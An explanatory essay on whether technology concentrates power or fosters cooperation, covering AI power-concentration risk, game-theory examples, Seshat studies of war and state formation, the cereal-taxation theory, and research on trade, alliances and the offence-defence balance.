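# How AI could concentrate power, and whether technology has made people cooperate or compete

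## What power and cooperation mean, and how technology's effect on them is tested

Historians, economists and political scientists have long studied how new technologies change who holds power, and whether they lead people to cooperate or to fight. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the printing press helped move power from the church towards city merchants, and factory machines moved it from landowners to the owners of capital. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the subject because it may replace many kinds of human work at once, whereas a spinning machine replaced one. Whoever controls the most capable systems might then need help from far fewer people, but cheap access to AI might also strengthen people who have little power today. Most of the evidence on whether such changes concentrate or spread power comes from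 earlier technologies.

### Power and its concentration

Power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, uses almost the same wording, borrowed from the sociologist Max Weber. This definition includes both power to do things and power over people, and someone can gain one without the other. A farmer who buys a tractor gains power to do things because he can plough more land, and nobody else has to lose by it. Power over people is mostly relative, since a landlord has more of it only if the tenants have less. A tractor can give a landlord both kinds of power if it replaces the tenants' labour, because he can then ignore their demands.

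The sociologist Michael Mann traced power over people to four sources. Ideological power is influence over what people believe and think is right; a medieval pope had it when he could release a king's subjects from their oath of obedience. Economic power is control over what others need in order to live or produce; a company has it if it owns the only mill in a valley. Military power is organised force; a general has it if his troops will march on the capital. Political power is the state's authority to make and enforce rules across a territory; a tax office has it without having soldiers. People convert one kind into another (a rich man buys a newspaper, a general makes himself president), but different people often hold the four kinds, and that separation is a check on power. Part of the worry about AI is that one technology could provide all four, because it could persuade, produce, fight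 and administer.

Power concentration is a shift that leaves a few people or organisations able to decide matters that many used to influence. Stead and Hobbs call it extreme and AI-driven only when it meets three conditions. First, AI must let a small group acquire power, for example through sole access to the best models or to the chips that run them. Second, the group must use that power to disempower a majority of people, whether politically, economically, by force or by controlling what they know. Third, the new order must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company with a long technical lead that is still constrained by courts and competitors meets only the first condition, and a dictatorship that collapses when the dictator dies fails the third. The 80,000 Hours definition is stricter. It requires a small number of people to make all the important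 decisions about the future, so even a successful AI-assisted coup in one country would be only a step towards it. Under both definitions, people can judge only long afterwards whether an order is irreversible.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that put a looser version of the question to 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds and covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity only of risks they knew something about. "Power centralization", which in this study included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, came fourth for severity, at 3.47 on a scale of 1 to 5. The three risks above it all scored 3.49, so its rank means little.

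On average, the experts gave an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are, and 11% if they make cost-effective efforts against it. The same efforts lowered the estimate for racing between AI developers by more, from about 17% to 7%. One expert explained that the organisations building AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, which technical measures alone can hardly undo. When all the experts named their top three concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, and only weapons and cyberattacks were named more often.

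The 18% includes outcomes much less severe than a worldwide dictatorship, because catastrophic harm was defined as at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or an equivalent intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy. For a change in the world economy, $100 billion is a low threshold. Some of the experts had also nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. They also list power centralisation among the risks that have no historical base rate to anchor an estimate.

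### How a technology can change the game

Cooperation is easiest to define with an example from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two villages, A and B, each decide whether to raid the other or keep the peace. The illustrative numbers below are units of food, with A's listed first.

| Choice | No boats | Boats allow trade | Boats and better weapons |
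|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 5, 5 | 9, 9 | 9, 9 |
| A raids, B keeps the peace | 8, 2 | 8, 2 | 12, 0 |
| A keeps the peace, B raids | 2, 8 | 2, 8 | 0, 12 |
| Both raid | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

Without boats there are always ten units to divide, so whatever one village gains, the other loses. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game. A village gets more by raiding whatever its neighbour does. It gets 8 units instead of 5 if the neighbour is peaceful, and 5 instead of 2 if the neighbour raids.

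Boats let the villages trade fish for grain, and the total rises to 18 if both keep the peace. A village that expects peace now does better by trading (9) than by raiding (8), but one that expects a raid still does better by raiding. So both villages can gain from the boats, but they need some reason to trust each other.

Better weapons can destroy that gain. They make a surprise attack more rewarding and open war more destructive, so each village again does better by raiding, whether its neighbour keeps the peace (12 against 9) or raids (2 against 0). In this Prisoner's Dilemma, both villages end up with 2 when they could have had 9.

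A court that fined every raider 4 units would reverse the result. A surprise attack would yield 8 units and open war minus 2, so peace would be the better choice whatever the other village did. Such a court is an institution, meaning a lasting rule or body that shapes what people can do to one another. Voting rights, unions and property laws are other examples. The court works only if both villages answer to it, as villages within one state usually do. States often have no such authority above them.

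Cooperation within a group and cooperation between groups therefore need separate accounts. In *Technology and Interdependence*, a lecture at Stanford, the journalist Robert Wright (2003) illustrated the difference with doubles tennis, where partners win or lose together but each pair can win only at the other's expense. The Carnegie Endowment's (2001) summary of Wright's argument gives an example of cooperation within a group: the Shoshone of North America, whose large rabbit nets required people to divide the work of a hunt. The two levels also affect each other, because a common enemy has often led people within a society to cooperate, according to the same summary. A technology of war can therefore increase cooperation within each side while setting the sides against each other.

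The table also treats each village as a single player, so it leaves out what happens within each one. If a chief owns A's only boat, he might keep the whole gain from trade, hire guards with it, and then take some of the food the villagers had before. This is capture, the use of a technology, or of the rules over it, to benefit the few who control it at others' expense. The table would still show trade between the villages as a success.

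### Three views of what technology tends to do

Wright is the best-known defender of the view that technology tends to widen cooperation. *Robert Wright's gloom-defying book Nonzero* (Satin, 2005) quotes what Wright's 2000 book calls history's core pattern, in which new technologies make new kinds of mutually profitable dealing possible and social structures then evolve to realise the gains. The two obstacles are lack of information, which better communication reduces, and lack of trust, which laws, governments and moral norms address. Wright's examples in his 2003 lecture ranged from the Hanseatic League, German trading towns that joined forces against pirates, to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to protect the ozone layer.

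Wright does not claim that the gains are automatic. In a *Time* article adapted from *Nonzero*, he described non-zero-sumness as the potential for mutually good or mutually bad outcomes. The lecture also covered terrorists, who recruit more easily as information becomes cheaper to send. According to *The God We Deserve*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview about his newer book on AI, Wright now sees two routes to global coordination, one deliberate and decentralised, the other through a coup or other seizure of power. Allowing for bad outcomes makes his thesis more plausible but harder to test, because few events could count against it if war is treated as encouraging cooperation and a dark century as a temporary setback.

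A less hopeful view is that technology tends to serve whoever controls it. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money". In his view, an invention may have many possible uses, but investors fund the profitable ones, and those spread. Karpf does not think this outcome is inevitable either, because regulation rewards some uses and punishes others. He complains that a handful of AI companies currently face very little regulation.

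In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that technology's effect depends on institutions. Drawing on a thousand years of cases, they find that most people gained from new technology only where they had enough power to claim a share of the benefits and to influence how others used it. Brown and Livingston reach a similar conclusion about communication and violence in *A New Approach to Assessing the Role of Technology* (2018). After Kenya's 2007 election, text messages spread rumours and helped people organise ethnic attacks. Before the 2013 election, local activists built a text-message network to counter rumours, and the vote stayed peaceful.

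These views all allow a role for rules and organisations, but they disagree about how reliably good ones appear. Wright expects societies to find them in the long run because there is so much to gain. Karpf expects the owners of a technology to get their way until somebody stops them. Acemoglu and Johnson think the outcome depends on political struggle, which can go either way and can take generations.

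Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has moved between these positions. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but saw no strong reason to think it would "preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", because AI can help both sides of a conflict. If anything, he thought it would help autocrats by improving propaganda and surveillance. He hoped that if a coalition of democracies held the most powerful AI, they could keep information flowing freely, and AI might then favour democracy everywhere.

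Amodei's writing of 2026 is darker. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he named four uses of AI that tend to favour autocracies: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic planning. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, a check that AI could remove. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, but also listed democratic governments and AI companies. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he concluded that neither governments nor companies could safely be trusted with AI alone, and that each needed checks. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was arguing that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. This is close to Acemoglu and Johnson's view, though Amodei has a large stake in the answer. Replying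 to an earlier essay in the series, Karpf argued that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and that the industry should not be left to police itself.

### Why correlation misleads

The Kenyan case shows how hard it is to settle such arguments with examples. Brown and Livingston cite evaluations that credit the peace messages with some of the calm in 2013, but Brown founded the group that sent the messages. Kenya also adopted a new constitution between the earlier, violent election and the peaceful one in 2013, so comparing the two elections can't show how much of the calm was due to the messages.

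Large samples do not solve the problem. Suppose a historian finds that towns with a printing press in 1500 had more merchants on their councils a century later. The press may have strengthened the merchants. But printers settled where they could sell books, often in towns whose merchants were already rich, so the merchants' wealth may have attracted the press. Or a good harbour may have attracted both printers and merchants. A simple comparison of towns with and without presses cannot distinguish between these explanations.

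Handing out presses by lottery would solve the difficulty, because the towns with and without presses would be alike on average in everything else. No such lottery took place, but researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, a historical accident that exposes some places or people to a change and spares similar ones. For example, if a licensing dispute leaves one side of a valley without phone masts for five years, the villages there show roughly what would have happened on the other side without phones. The comparison is reliable only if the two sides were alike beforehand, which researchers check by comparing their earlier records.

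Often the accident only makes the technology more likely, and researchers then use it as an instrumental variable. Printing with movable type spread through Europe from Mainz, so towns near Mainz tended to get presses earlier. In a made-up example, nearby towns were 30 percentage points more likely than distant ones to have a press by 1500, and merchants later held 6 more council seats in every hundred there. If distance from Mainz affected the councils only through the press, then a 30-point rise in the chance of having a press produced those 6 seats, and a press itself added 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 seats in every hundred. That estimate would be too high if merchants near Mainz also gained seats because trade on the Rhine made them richer. No statistical test can fully rule this out, so readers have to judge it from the history.

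These methods test some of the competing views better than others. If institutions decide the outcome, the same technology should have different effects under different rules, and researchers can look for that directly. Wright's claim is harder to test because it concerns the whole species over thousands of years, and there is only one such history to observe. Estimates of the effects of presses or phones come from particular places and decades, so applying them to AI requires a further argument that the mechanism that shifted power then still operates now.

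## Farming, weapons and the growth of states

Until about 10,000 years ago, people lived in societies of a few hundred or a few thousand. A modern state can have more than a billion citizens, who pay taxes to the same government although most of them will never meet. Kings, tax collectors and entrenched class divisions emerged over the same period, so cooperation and hierarchy grew together. Two rival theories explain how technology contributed. In one, wars between groups favored those whose members cooperated, and better weapons strengthened this effect. In the other, cereal farming produced food that would-be rulers could seize.

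To compare the theories, researchers divide history into regions and centuries and check whether large states arose where and when each theory predicts.

### War as a reason to cooperate

Suppose ten chiefdoms share a plain, and one of them learns to fight on horseback. Its neighbours may lose everything in a single campaign. Those that can raise, feed and control a large army will survive, and some of them will adopt the horsemen's system of officers and tax collectors as well as their use of horses. Conquerors absorb the rest. After several centuries, a few large societies occupy the plain, and their members cooperate on a much larger scale than before, although nobody planned this.

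According to this theory, called cultural multilevel selection, practices that help a group survive spread along with the group, even if they harm many of its members. Peter Turchin, one of its main defenders, concludes in *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025) that competition between societies led to oppression and inequality inside them, but also to institutions that improved people's welfare. He acknowledges that the theory is still controversial.

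To test this theory and its rivals, Turchin and many collaborators built Seshat, a databank of past societies. They chose 35 regions, each about 100 kilometres across, and deliberately included some where complex societies arose early and others where they arose late. For each century, they recorded facts about the polity, or independent political unit, that controlled each region. The version used in their studies of war covers 373 polities, from villages to empires.

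Large states may have had good weapons because they invented them, rather than because the weapons helped them grow. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, therefore examined what drove military technology. They recorded whether each of 46 technologies was present, including types of armour, projectile, fortification and transport animal, and combined the results into one score. A region's score tended to rise when the world's population was larger, when the region lay near the Silk Routes across Eurasia, and when iron and cavalry had arrived. Societies also tended to be better armed if they spoke a language related to that of a well-armed society. The size of a polity and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea, for example, invented cavalry.

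Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, then asked what made societies grow. They measured three outcomes: a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and the extent to which its government used specialists such as full-time judges and officials. They drew 17 possible causes from the main theories and compared more than 100,000 combinations of them. The joint spread of iron and cavalry was by far the strongest predictor of all three outcomes a century later. Farm yields also predicted all three. The wider weapons score and the number of years since a region took up farming each predicted two of the three.

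Farming alone was not enough to produce large states. It usually preceded the first large state by about two thousand years, and 23% of the world regions where it was common by 500 BCE still had no large state in 1500 CE.

Markets, money, writing and public works had no reliable effect. Models that combined farming with these factors fitted the data so much worse than models that combined it with war that, by the usual statistical standard, they had essentially no support. This fits poorly with the more hopeful half of Wright's thesis, that people build larger societies to gain from trade and communication. Turchin and colleagues suspect that trade and public works helped hold large societies together after war had created them.

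The 2022 study also gives an equation for a society's size, which shows how large the effect of weapons might be:

size next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × size − 0.04 × size² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

Size is on a logarithmic scale, where 3 means roughly a thousand people and 6 means a million. The last term is 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry and 2 for one with both. In a region that harvests one tonne per hectare and has farmed for 3,000 years, a society without iron or cavalry settles at a size of about 4.6, or some 36,000 people. With both, it settles at about 6, or a million people, and after four centuries it has covered two thirds of the distance on that scale. In the major parts of Eurasia, very large empires did appear three or four centuries after cavalry.

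### What the lagged regressions can show

The equation comes from a lagged regression, which predicts each century's outcome from the previous century's conditions. It tests whether, of two societies that start at the same size, the one with cavalry is larger a hundred years later. In this comparison the weapons come before the growth, an order that a simple correlation can't show. The method also accounts for the tendency of large societies to stay large.

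Turchin and colleagues checked the equations by leaving out one of ten world regions at a time and predicting its history from the other nine. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in each outcome, though much of that accuracy arises because large societies tend to stay large.

Evidence that one change came before another is still weaker than evidence from a natural experiment. Some unmeasured factor, such as a better method of organising officials, may have spread along the same routes as horses. Iron and cavalry also spread so closely together that Turchin and colleagues could not separate their effects. Because iron made ploughs and axes as well as swords, part of the apparent effect of war may be due to more food. For such reasons, they call their causal conclusions provisional.

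Individual cases give limited support to the idea that new weapons help states grow. When Captain Cook's expedition reached Hawaii in 1778, at least four chiefdoms ruled the islands. Soon after Western weapons became available, one of the rulers, Kamehameha I, used them to unite the archipelago. The Inca fit this pattern less well, since they built a huge empire without horses or iron. Turchin and colleagues point to their llamas, which could carry supplies. In *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026), the historian Walter Scheidel replies that llamas do little to explain such a large and diverse empire. Scheidel also found that historians rarely cite this research, so the people who know each society best have done little to check it.

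### The dispute over missing evidence

Seshat gives a polity a 1 for a weapon if there is evidence that its people used it, and a 0 if there is none. Turchin and colleagues defend this rule by saying they care about which weapons people used, whether or not others knew of them. But large literate states leave more ruins and records than small societies do. A small society could look poorly armed because its wooden shields rotted, which would create a false link between weapons and the size of a society.

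A similar problem undid an earlier Seshat study, which had concluded that belief in moralising gods, who punish wrongdoing, appeared only after societies had reached about a million people. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that 61% of the data points on such beliefs were missing, mostly for smaller societies, and that the Seshat team had recoded them as absence of belief. According to its preprint, when Beheim and colleagues used only the known values or filled the gaps by standard statistical methods, belief in moralising gods instead came before the growth in complexity.

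The Seshat team retracted the study. In a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, they maintain that its main findings still hold. Other critics had already questioned how research assistants and experts divided the work of coding the data. Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020) defended the procedure in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*.

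The 2022 study of war is less vulnerable. Turchin and colleagues ran the analysis on 20 versions of the data, filling most gaps in the possible causes with different plausible values each time. Their strongest predictor also relies on separate research into when iron and cavalry reached each area, so it depends less on which weapons archaeologists happened to find. The weapons score is more vulnerable because it stands in for the intensity of war, and direct evidence of how destructive wars were is missing for most societies. The two are closely correlated where both are known, but those societies are well documented and may not be typical.

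### Food that rulers can take

The second theory starts from problems with the traditional explanation of how farming led to states, in which farmers grew more than they needed and the surplus fed kings, priests and soldiers. Before modern times, extra food usually led to population growth, and the additional people ate the surplus. Hunters also improved their techniques over thousands of years, but they did not come to be ruled by kings.

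*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and colleagues, 2019; manuscript of a paper published in 2022) argues that the growth of states depended on appropriability, or how easily someone other than the producer can seize or tax what is produced. Wheat ripens all at once, so farmers have to store it, and a tax collector knows when and where to find it. It also keeps for a long time and packs many calories into a cartload. Cassava, a tropical root, can stay in the ground until a family wants to eat it. It rots soon after it is dug up, and roots and tubers are about 70% water, so carrying them to a distant capital makes little sense.

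On this account, taxation creates the surplus that feeds rulers. Suppose 100 families grow 100 loads of grain and eat all of it. A chief begins to take 10 loads a year, and hunger reduces the number of families to 80. Each remaining family now has more land and grows more than it eats. Together they grow 90 loads, eat 80 and give the chief 10.

Farmers who can grow tubers have a way out. In simplified form, a farmer grows cereals only if

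(1 − t) × cereal yield > tuber yield

where t is the share of the cereals that tax collectors or bandits take, and nobody can take the tubers. With yields of 100 and 70, a tax of 20% leaves the farmer 80 from cereals, which is better than 70. A tax of 40% leaves only 60, so the farmer switches to tubers and the ruler gets nothing. The switch comes at 30%.

The most a ruler can collect is therefore the difference between the two yields. If better soil raised them to 200 and 190, the farmer would have far more food, but the ruler could take at most 10. On poor land with yields of 60 and 10, the ruler could take almost 50. A ruler also has to pay for soldiers and tax collectors. If they cost 20 per farm, only the poor land can support a state.

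The same arithmetic applies wherever people depend on something another party controls. Suppose a business earns 100 with the best AI model and 70 with an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The owner of the best model can charge the business at most 30. If the open-weight model disappeared and there was no other substitute, the limit would rise to 100.

In the full model of Mayshar and colleagues, farmers can gain even from a selfish ruler. If bandits would take 40% of a 100-unit grain harvest, farmers grow tubers instead and eat 70 units. A ruler who keeps the bandits away and takes 25% of the grain leaves them with 75. This result generously assumes that the ruler protects farmers completely and keeps to the promised tax rate. A ruler who could raise the tax after the harvest would leave the farmers no better off than the bandits did.

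### Testing the cereal theory

Mayshar and colleagues first used the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a collection of data on 1,267 preindustrial societies. It ranks political organisation on a five-level scale, from no authority above the local community, through small and large chiefdoms, to states and large states. Societies that relied on cereals ranked 0.7 levels higher on average. But the causation could run the other way, because rulers may have forced people to grow cereals.

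To get round this, they used crop suitability as an instrumental variable, as the earlier example did with distance from Mainz. They used climate data to calculate how many more calories the best cereal could yield in each place than the best root or tuber. Where this advantage was one standard deviation larger, a typical difference between places, societies were about 20 percentage points more likely to rely on cereals and ranked 0.24 of a step higher. Dividing 0.24 by 0.20 gives an effect of about 1.2 steps for growing cereals, roughly the difference between a large chiefdom and a state. Their own estimate, from 952 societies, was 1.17 steps.

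Land productivity made no significant difference after controlling for cereals. But the effect of cereals was less consistent than the paper suggests. It fell to 0.86 after controlling for land productivity, with a margin of error that included zero. When the analysis also compared societies only with others on the same continent, the effect was 1.06 and statistically significant.

Taxation is central to the theory, but the evidence on it is limited. Growing cereals raised the tax burden by about one point on a scale from 0 to 2, though only 56 societies had usable records. Most of the *Atlas* also describes people of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, long after the first states arose.

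For earlier times, Mayshar and colleagues mapped the wild relatives of modern crops, which show what people in each area could have domesticated. They compared areas in 450 CE on an index where 0 means no government above the tribe, 0.75 a chiefdom and 1 a state. Areas with wild cereals but no wild roots or tubers scored about 0.5 higher, a large difference given that the average was 0.38. Areas with both kinds of plant scored no higher than areas with neither, as the theory predicts if farmers used tubers to avoid taxes. Ancient cities followed a similar pattern. In a grid of the world's land, 21% of the squares with only wild cereals contained a city founded by 400 CE, compared with 1.3% of the others. The gap was about half as large among squares within the same modern country, and the list of cities covered only the Old World.

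These maps could still reflect some other difference between regions, such as tropical disease. The Columbian Exchange, the transfer of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, is a better test because it changed what the same places could grow. Before it, the Americas had four of the study's 15 crops (maize, cassava and two kinds of potato), and the Old World had yams and the ten other cereals. Mayshar and colleagues followed the territories of 151 modern countries from 1000 to 1950 and compared each with its own past. A rise of one standard deviation in the cereal advantage raised the index by 0.19, or by 0.27 when they allowed for changes in land productivity. Those changes had no significant effect themselves.

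Before 1500, the places that would later gain a larger cereal advantage were not already moving towards more hierarchy, which supports a causal reading. However, most of the effect appeared in the sixteenth century, while Mayshar and colleagues date the adoption of American crops in Europe and Africa to the seventeenth. Colonial conquest was already changing governments in the sixteenth century. Excluding the periods when countries were colonies or protectorates reduced the effect by about a third, but it remained significant. Conquest may therefore explain part of the result, and it is hard to see how crops that few farmers had yet planted could explain the earliest part.

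### Can both theories be right?

The two research groups disagree about crops. Turchin and colleagues included cereals among their 17 possible causes and found no significant effect. Cereals appeared in only one of their three best models, with a negative estimate. Turchin's group also found that higher yields led to larger societies, while Mayshar and colleagues found no benefit from more productive land.

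The studies may differ partly because they measured different things. Seshat's yield figures rise as farmers improve their methods, but Mayshar and colleagues estimated what land could produce with simple methods and rain alone. The Seshat study also measures how much a society grew from one century to the next, whereas most of the crop tests measure whether a place had a state at all. A storable crop might help a first state to form and matter less for its later growth. Nobody has yet tested that explanation with both sets of data.

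The two mechanisms can also reinforce each other. Stored grain can feed an army on the march. Mayshar and colleagues point out that it also makes a neighbour worth attacking and lets the winner collect from the losers every year. Their tests cannot separate these effects from taxation, or from the possibility that villages needed leaders to manage shared granaries.

Both theories make it harder to treat a society's size as a measure of willing cooperation. Seshat records soldiers, officials and courts, but a conscript threatened with death counts the same as a volunteer. In *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies*, Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026) found that a society's complexity rises with roughly the sixth root of its population, so a society with ten times as many people is about 1.5 times as complex. They take this as evidence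 that complexity makes large-scale cooperation possible. But forced labour also needs overseers and record keepers, so the same pattern could arise where most people had little choice.

### How larger societies treated their enemies

Learning to cooperate with millions of strangers at home might have made people more merciful to strangers abroad, but larger states could also organise larger massacres. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, tested both possibilities on 73 societies, most of them described by ethnographers. Each society received a score from 1 to 8 for how many kinds of enemy its fighters tended to kill, from young men only to people of both sexes and all ages, including infants. The measure of social complexity combined population, levels of government and political centralisation.

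Complexity made no clear difference. A one-unit increase had an estimated effect of −0.13 points (95% interval −0.83 to 0.58), so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Societies that expanded by conquest scored about one point higher than others, but the interval for that difference also included zero. In 33 of the 73 societies, fighters at least sometimes killed enemies of every age and both sexes.

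Earlier studies had reached conflicting results. One survey of 42 societies found that centralised ones were more likely to kill women and children, while an older study found that the killing of captives declined as agriculture advanced. Small societies could also have strict rules. Among the Mae Enga of Papua New Guinea, custom protected women, children and the wounded. The Kapauku, also of New Guinea, forbade warriors to injure women, even those who attacked them, but allowed the killing of very small boys.

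Basava's result is weak evidence against the idea that wider cooperation at home brings restraint abroad. The sample was not random, and it leaves out wars between nation states from the First World War onwards. The score also counts the kinds of victim rather than the number of victims, so an army that wipes out a city and a raiding party that wipes out a camp both get an 8.

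## Trade, nuclear weapons and the frequency of war

Wars between states became much rarer in the second half of the twentieth century. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) reports about 56 wars a year for every 100,000 pairs of countries between 1820 and 1959, but only 5 between 1960 and 2000. Part of that drop comes from the growth in the number of countries, from 23 in 1816 to 192 in 2003, because many of the new pairs, such as Botswana and Latvia, are too far apart to fight. But the rate per country also fell, by about two thirds.

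Container shipping and nuclear weapons spread over the same decades. From the 1960s, container ships cut the cost of moving goods, and world exports rose from 7% of global output in 1950 to 25% in 2012. Nuclear weapons gave a few governments the means to destroy an enemy's cities within hours. Either technology could have made war less attractive, but so could rising incomes or the spread of democracy, and the trend alone doesn't show which of them did. Rising incomes also drove much of the growth in trade. Jackson and Nei cite an estimate that they accounted for 67% of it in rich countries between the late 1950s and late 1980s, compared with 8% for cheaper transport.

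### How trade changes the cost of war

If two countries depend on each other's goods, both have more to lose from a war, because it would cut off the supply. But war harms both sides even when they don't trade, and some settlement would usually leave both better off than fighting. One explanation for why governments fight anyway is that each knows its own likely losses better than its rival does and understates them to get a better deal, and the talks fail if both bluff too much.

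The economists Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, use a simple formula for this:

chance of peace = ((A's loss from war + B's loss from war) ÷ η)²

The chance of peace cannot exceed 1. The losses are the consumption each country would give up in a war, and η (eta) measures how uncertain the two governments are about each other's position. Suppose η is 10, and in a war A would lose 6 units and B would lose 4. Peace is then certain, but A has more to lose, so on average it has to concede half the difference, or 1 unit, to settle the dispute. Now suppose A finds other suppliers and its loss from war falls to 4. On average it no longer has to concede anything, but the chance of peace falls to 64%.

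Cheap shipping can therefore have opposite effects. More trade with a rival increases the economic losses from a war with it, but more trade with other countries makes the rival easier to replace as a trading partner.

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, looked for both effects in data from 1950 to 2000. Their main sample had 223,788 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year, and 1,223 of them involved a military conflict. They first checked that conflict disrupts trade. Trade between opponents fell more than a third below its expected level and took about 17 years to recover, but their trade with other countries barely changed.

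They then estimated how the growth of trade since 1970 had changed the risk of conflict in 2000. The effects were largest for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart.

| Trade levels | Yearly chance of conflict between near neighbours |
|---|---|
| Actual levels in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other back at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with all other countries back at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
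| Both back at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

On these figures, three decades of globalisation raised the risk of conflict between near neighbours by about a fifth. The same theory implies that globalisation makes a world war less likely, because when every country belongs to one of two warring blocs, neither bloc can turn to outside suppliers.

The evidence that trade with the rest of the world raises the risk of conflict between two countries is stronger than the evidence that trade between them lowers it. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with its own past, the first effect remained but the second was no longer clear. They attribute the unclear result to poor trade records for hostile countries. Most of the conflicts they studied were threats or small clashes, and only 134 were wars with at least 1,000 military deaths.

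Jackson and Nei reach a more hopeful conclusion by studying alliances. In their model, maintaining an alliance takes resources, so a country that cares only about defence keeps no more allies than it needs. That leaves it exposed if some of its allies join forces against it. They proved that without trade no network of alliances is stable, whatever weapons the countries have, unless even the weakest country can hold off any two others, in which case no country needs allies. If allies also trade, they have a reason to keep more alliances than defence requires, and the extra ones deter attackers.

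The historical record fits this account. The average country had 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950 and 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. The chance that an alliance would still exist five years later rose from 70% to 95%. From 1950 to 2000, each additional trading partner was associated with roughly 8% lower odds that a country was at war. But that estimate was no longer statistically significant when Jackson and Nei compared each country with its own past, so some other feature of countries with many trading partners, such as wealth, may explain the lower odds.

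An additional trading partner thus seems to raise the risk of conflict in one study and lower it in the other. Both could be right if partners make a country more willing to start disputes with a neighbour but are also more willing to defend one another against a full invasion. If so, states should be less likely to attack a country whose allies they trade with. Earlier research had found this pattern for disputes short of war. In *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, Choi (2024) repeated the analysis for wars and found no statistically significant effect. Choi concludes that such trade does not prevent war. However, the estimated effect was larger than for lesser disputes but much less precise, because wars are too rare for even more than a million observations to settle the question.

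People now use the same ideas to argue about cutting trade with rivals. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, this reduced what Ukraine stood to lose in a war by almost 2% of its consumption, but raised the probability of war by more than five percentage points. They assumed that the risk was zero in 1995 to estimate this increase, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't explain why Russia invaded. In an earlier paper on the United States and China, *The Fragmentation Paradox* (2025), they calculated that the best American tariff on Chinese goods is 13% if one ignores the risk of war and 8% if one counts it. For the 8% figure, they assumed that war is unlikely to begin with. If war is already likely, a country gains more from reducing its dependence in advance.

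### Why states arm against each other

Even governments that want peace may prepare for war, because no authority above them can enforce an agreement. A country that buys tanks to protect itself makes its neighbour less safe. The neighbour cannot be sure what the tanks are for, so it buys more of its own, and both end up poorer and more frightened. This is called the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), compared it to Rousseau's story of a stag hunt, in which each hunter benefits from cooperating only if the others cooperate too, as was the case for the two villages with boats.

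According to Jervis, technology and geography can ease the dilemma in two ways. They can make defence easier than attack, so that a state can protect itself without matching every weapon its neighbour buys. They can also make defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Building a fortress shows peaceful intentions because a fortress cannot be used to invade, whereas a tank can be used for attack or defence. The situation is most dangerous when attack is easier and the weapons look alike, because even a peaceful state may then decide to strike first.

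The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attack and defence. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If it takes $3 million of troops to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1. They were answering critics who said the concept had no agreed definition and nobody could measure it.

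A single ratio can also mislead, because the balance may change when both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the example of France's Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along part of its eastern border. In 1940 Germany attacked through Belgium, where France had not extended the line, partly because of the cost. With twice the resources on both sides, France might have closed the gap, and the extra German divisions would have had no easy way round.

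Attacks on software can follow a similar pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search for them independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. If each side finds 10%, the attackers know of 10 flaws and the defenders have probably fixed one of those, which leaves 9 to exploit. If each finds half, 25 are left. If each finds 90%, 9 are left again. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. This assumes that defenders install their fixes promptly, which many organisations fail to do. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern for ground invasions and some cyberattacks, and perhaps for drone swarms, but probably not for missile defence. They think AI will matter partly because it lets both sides find more flaws and deploy more weapons.

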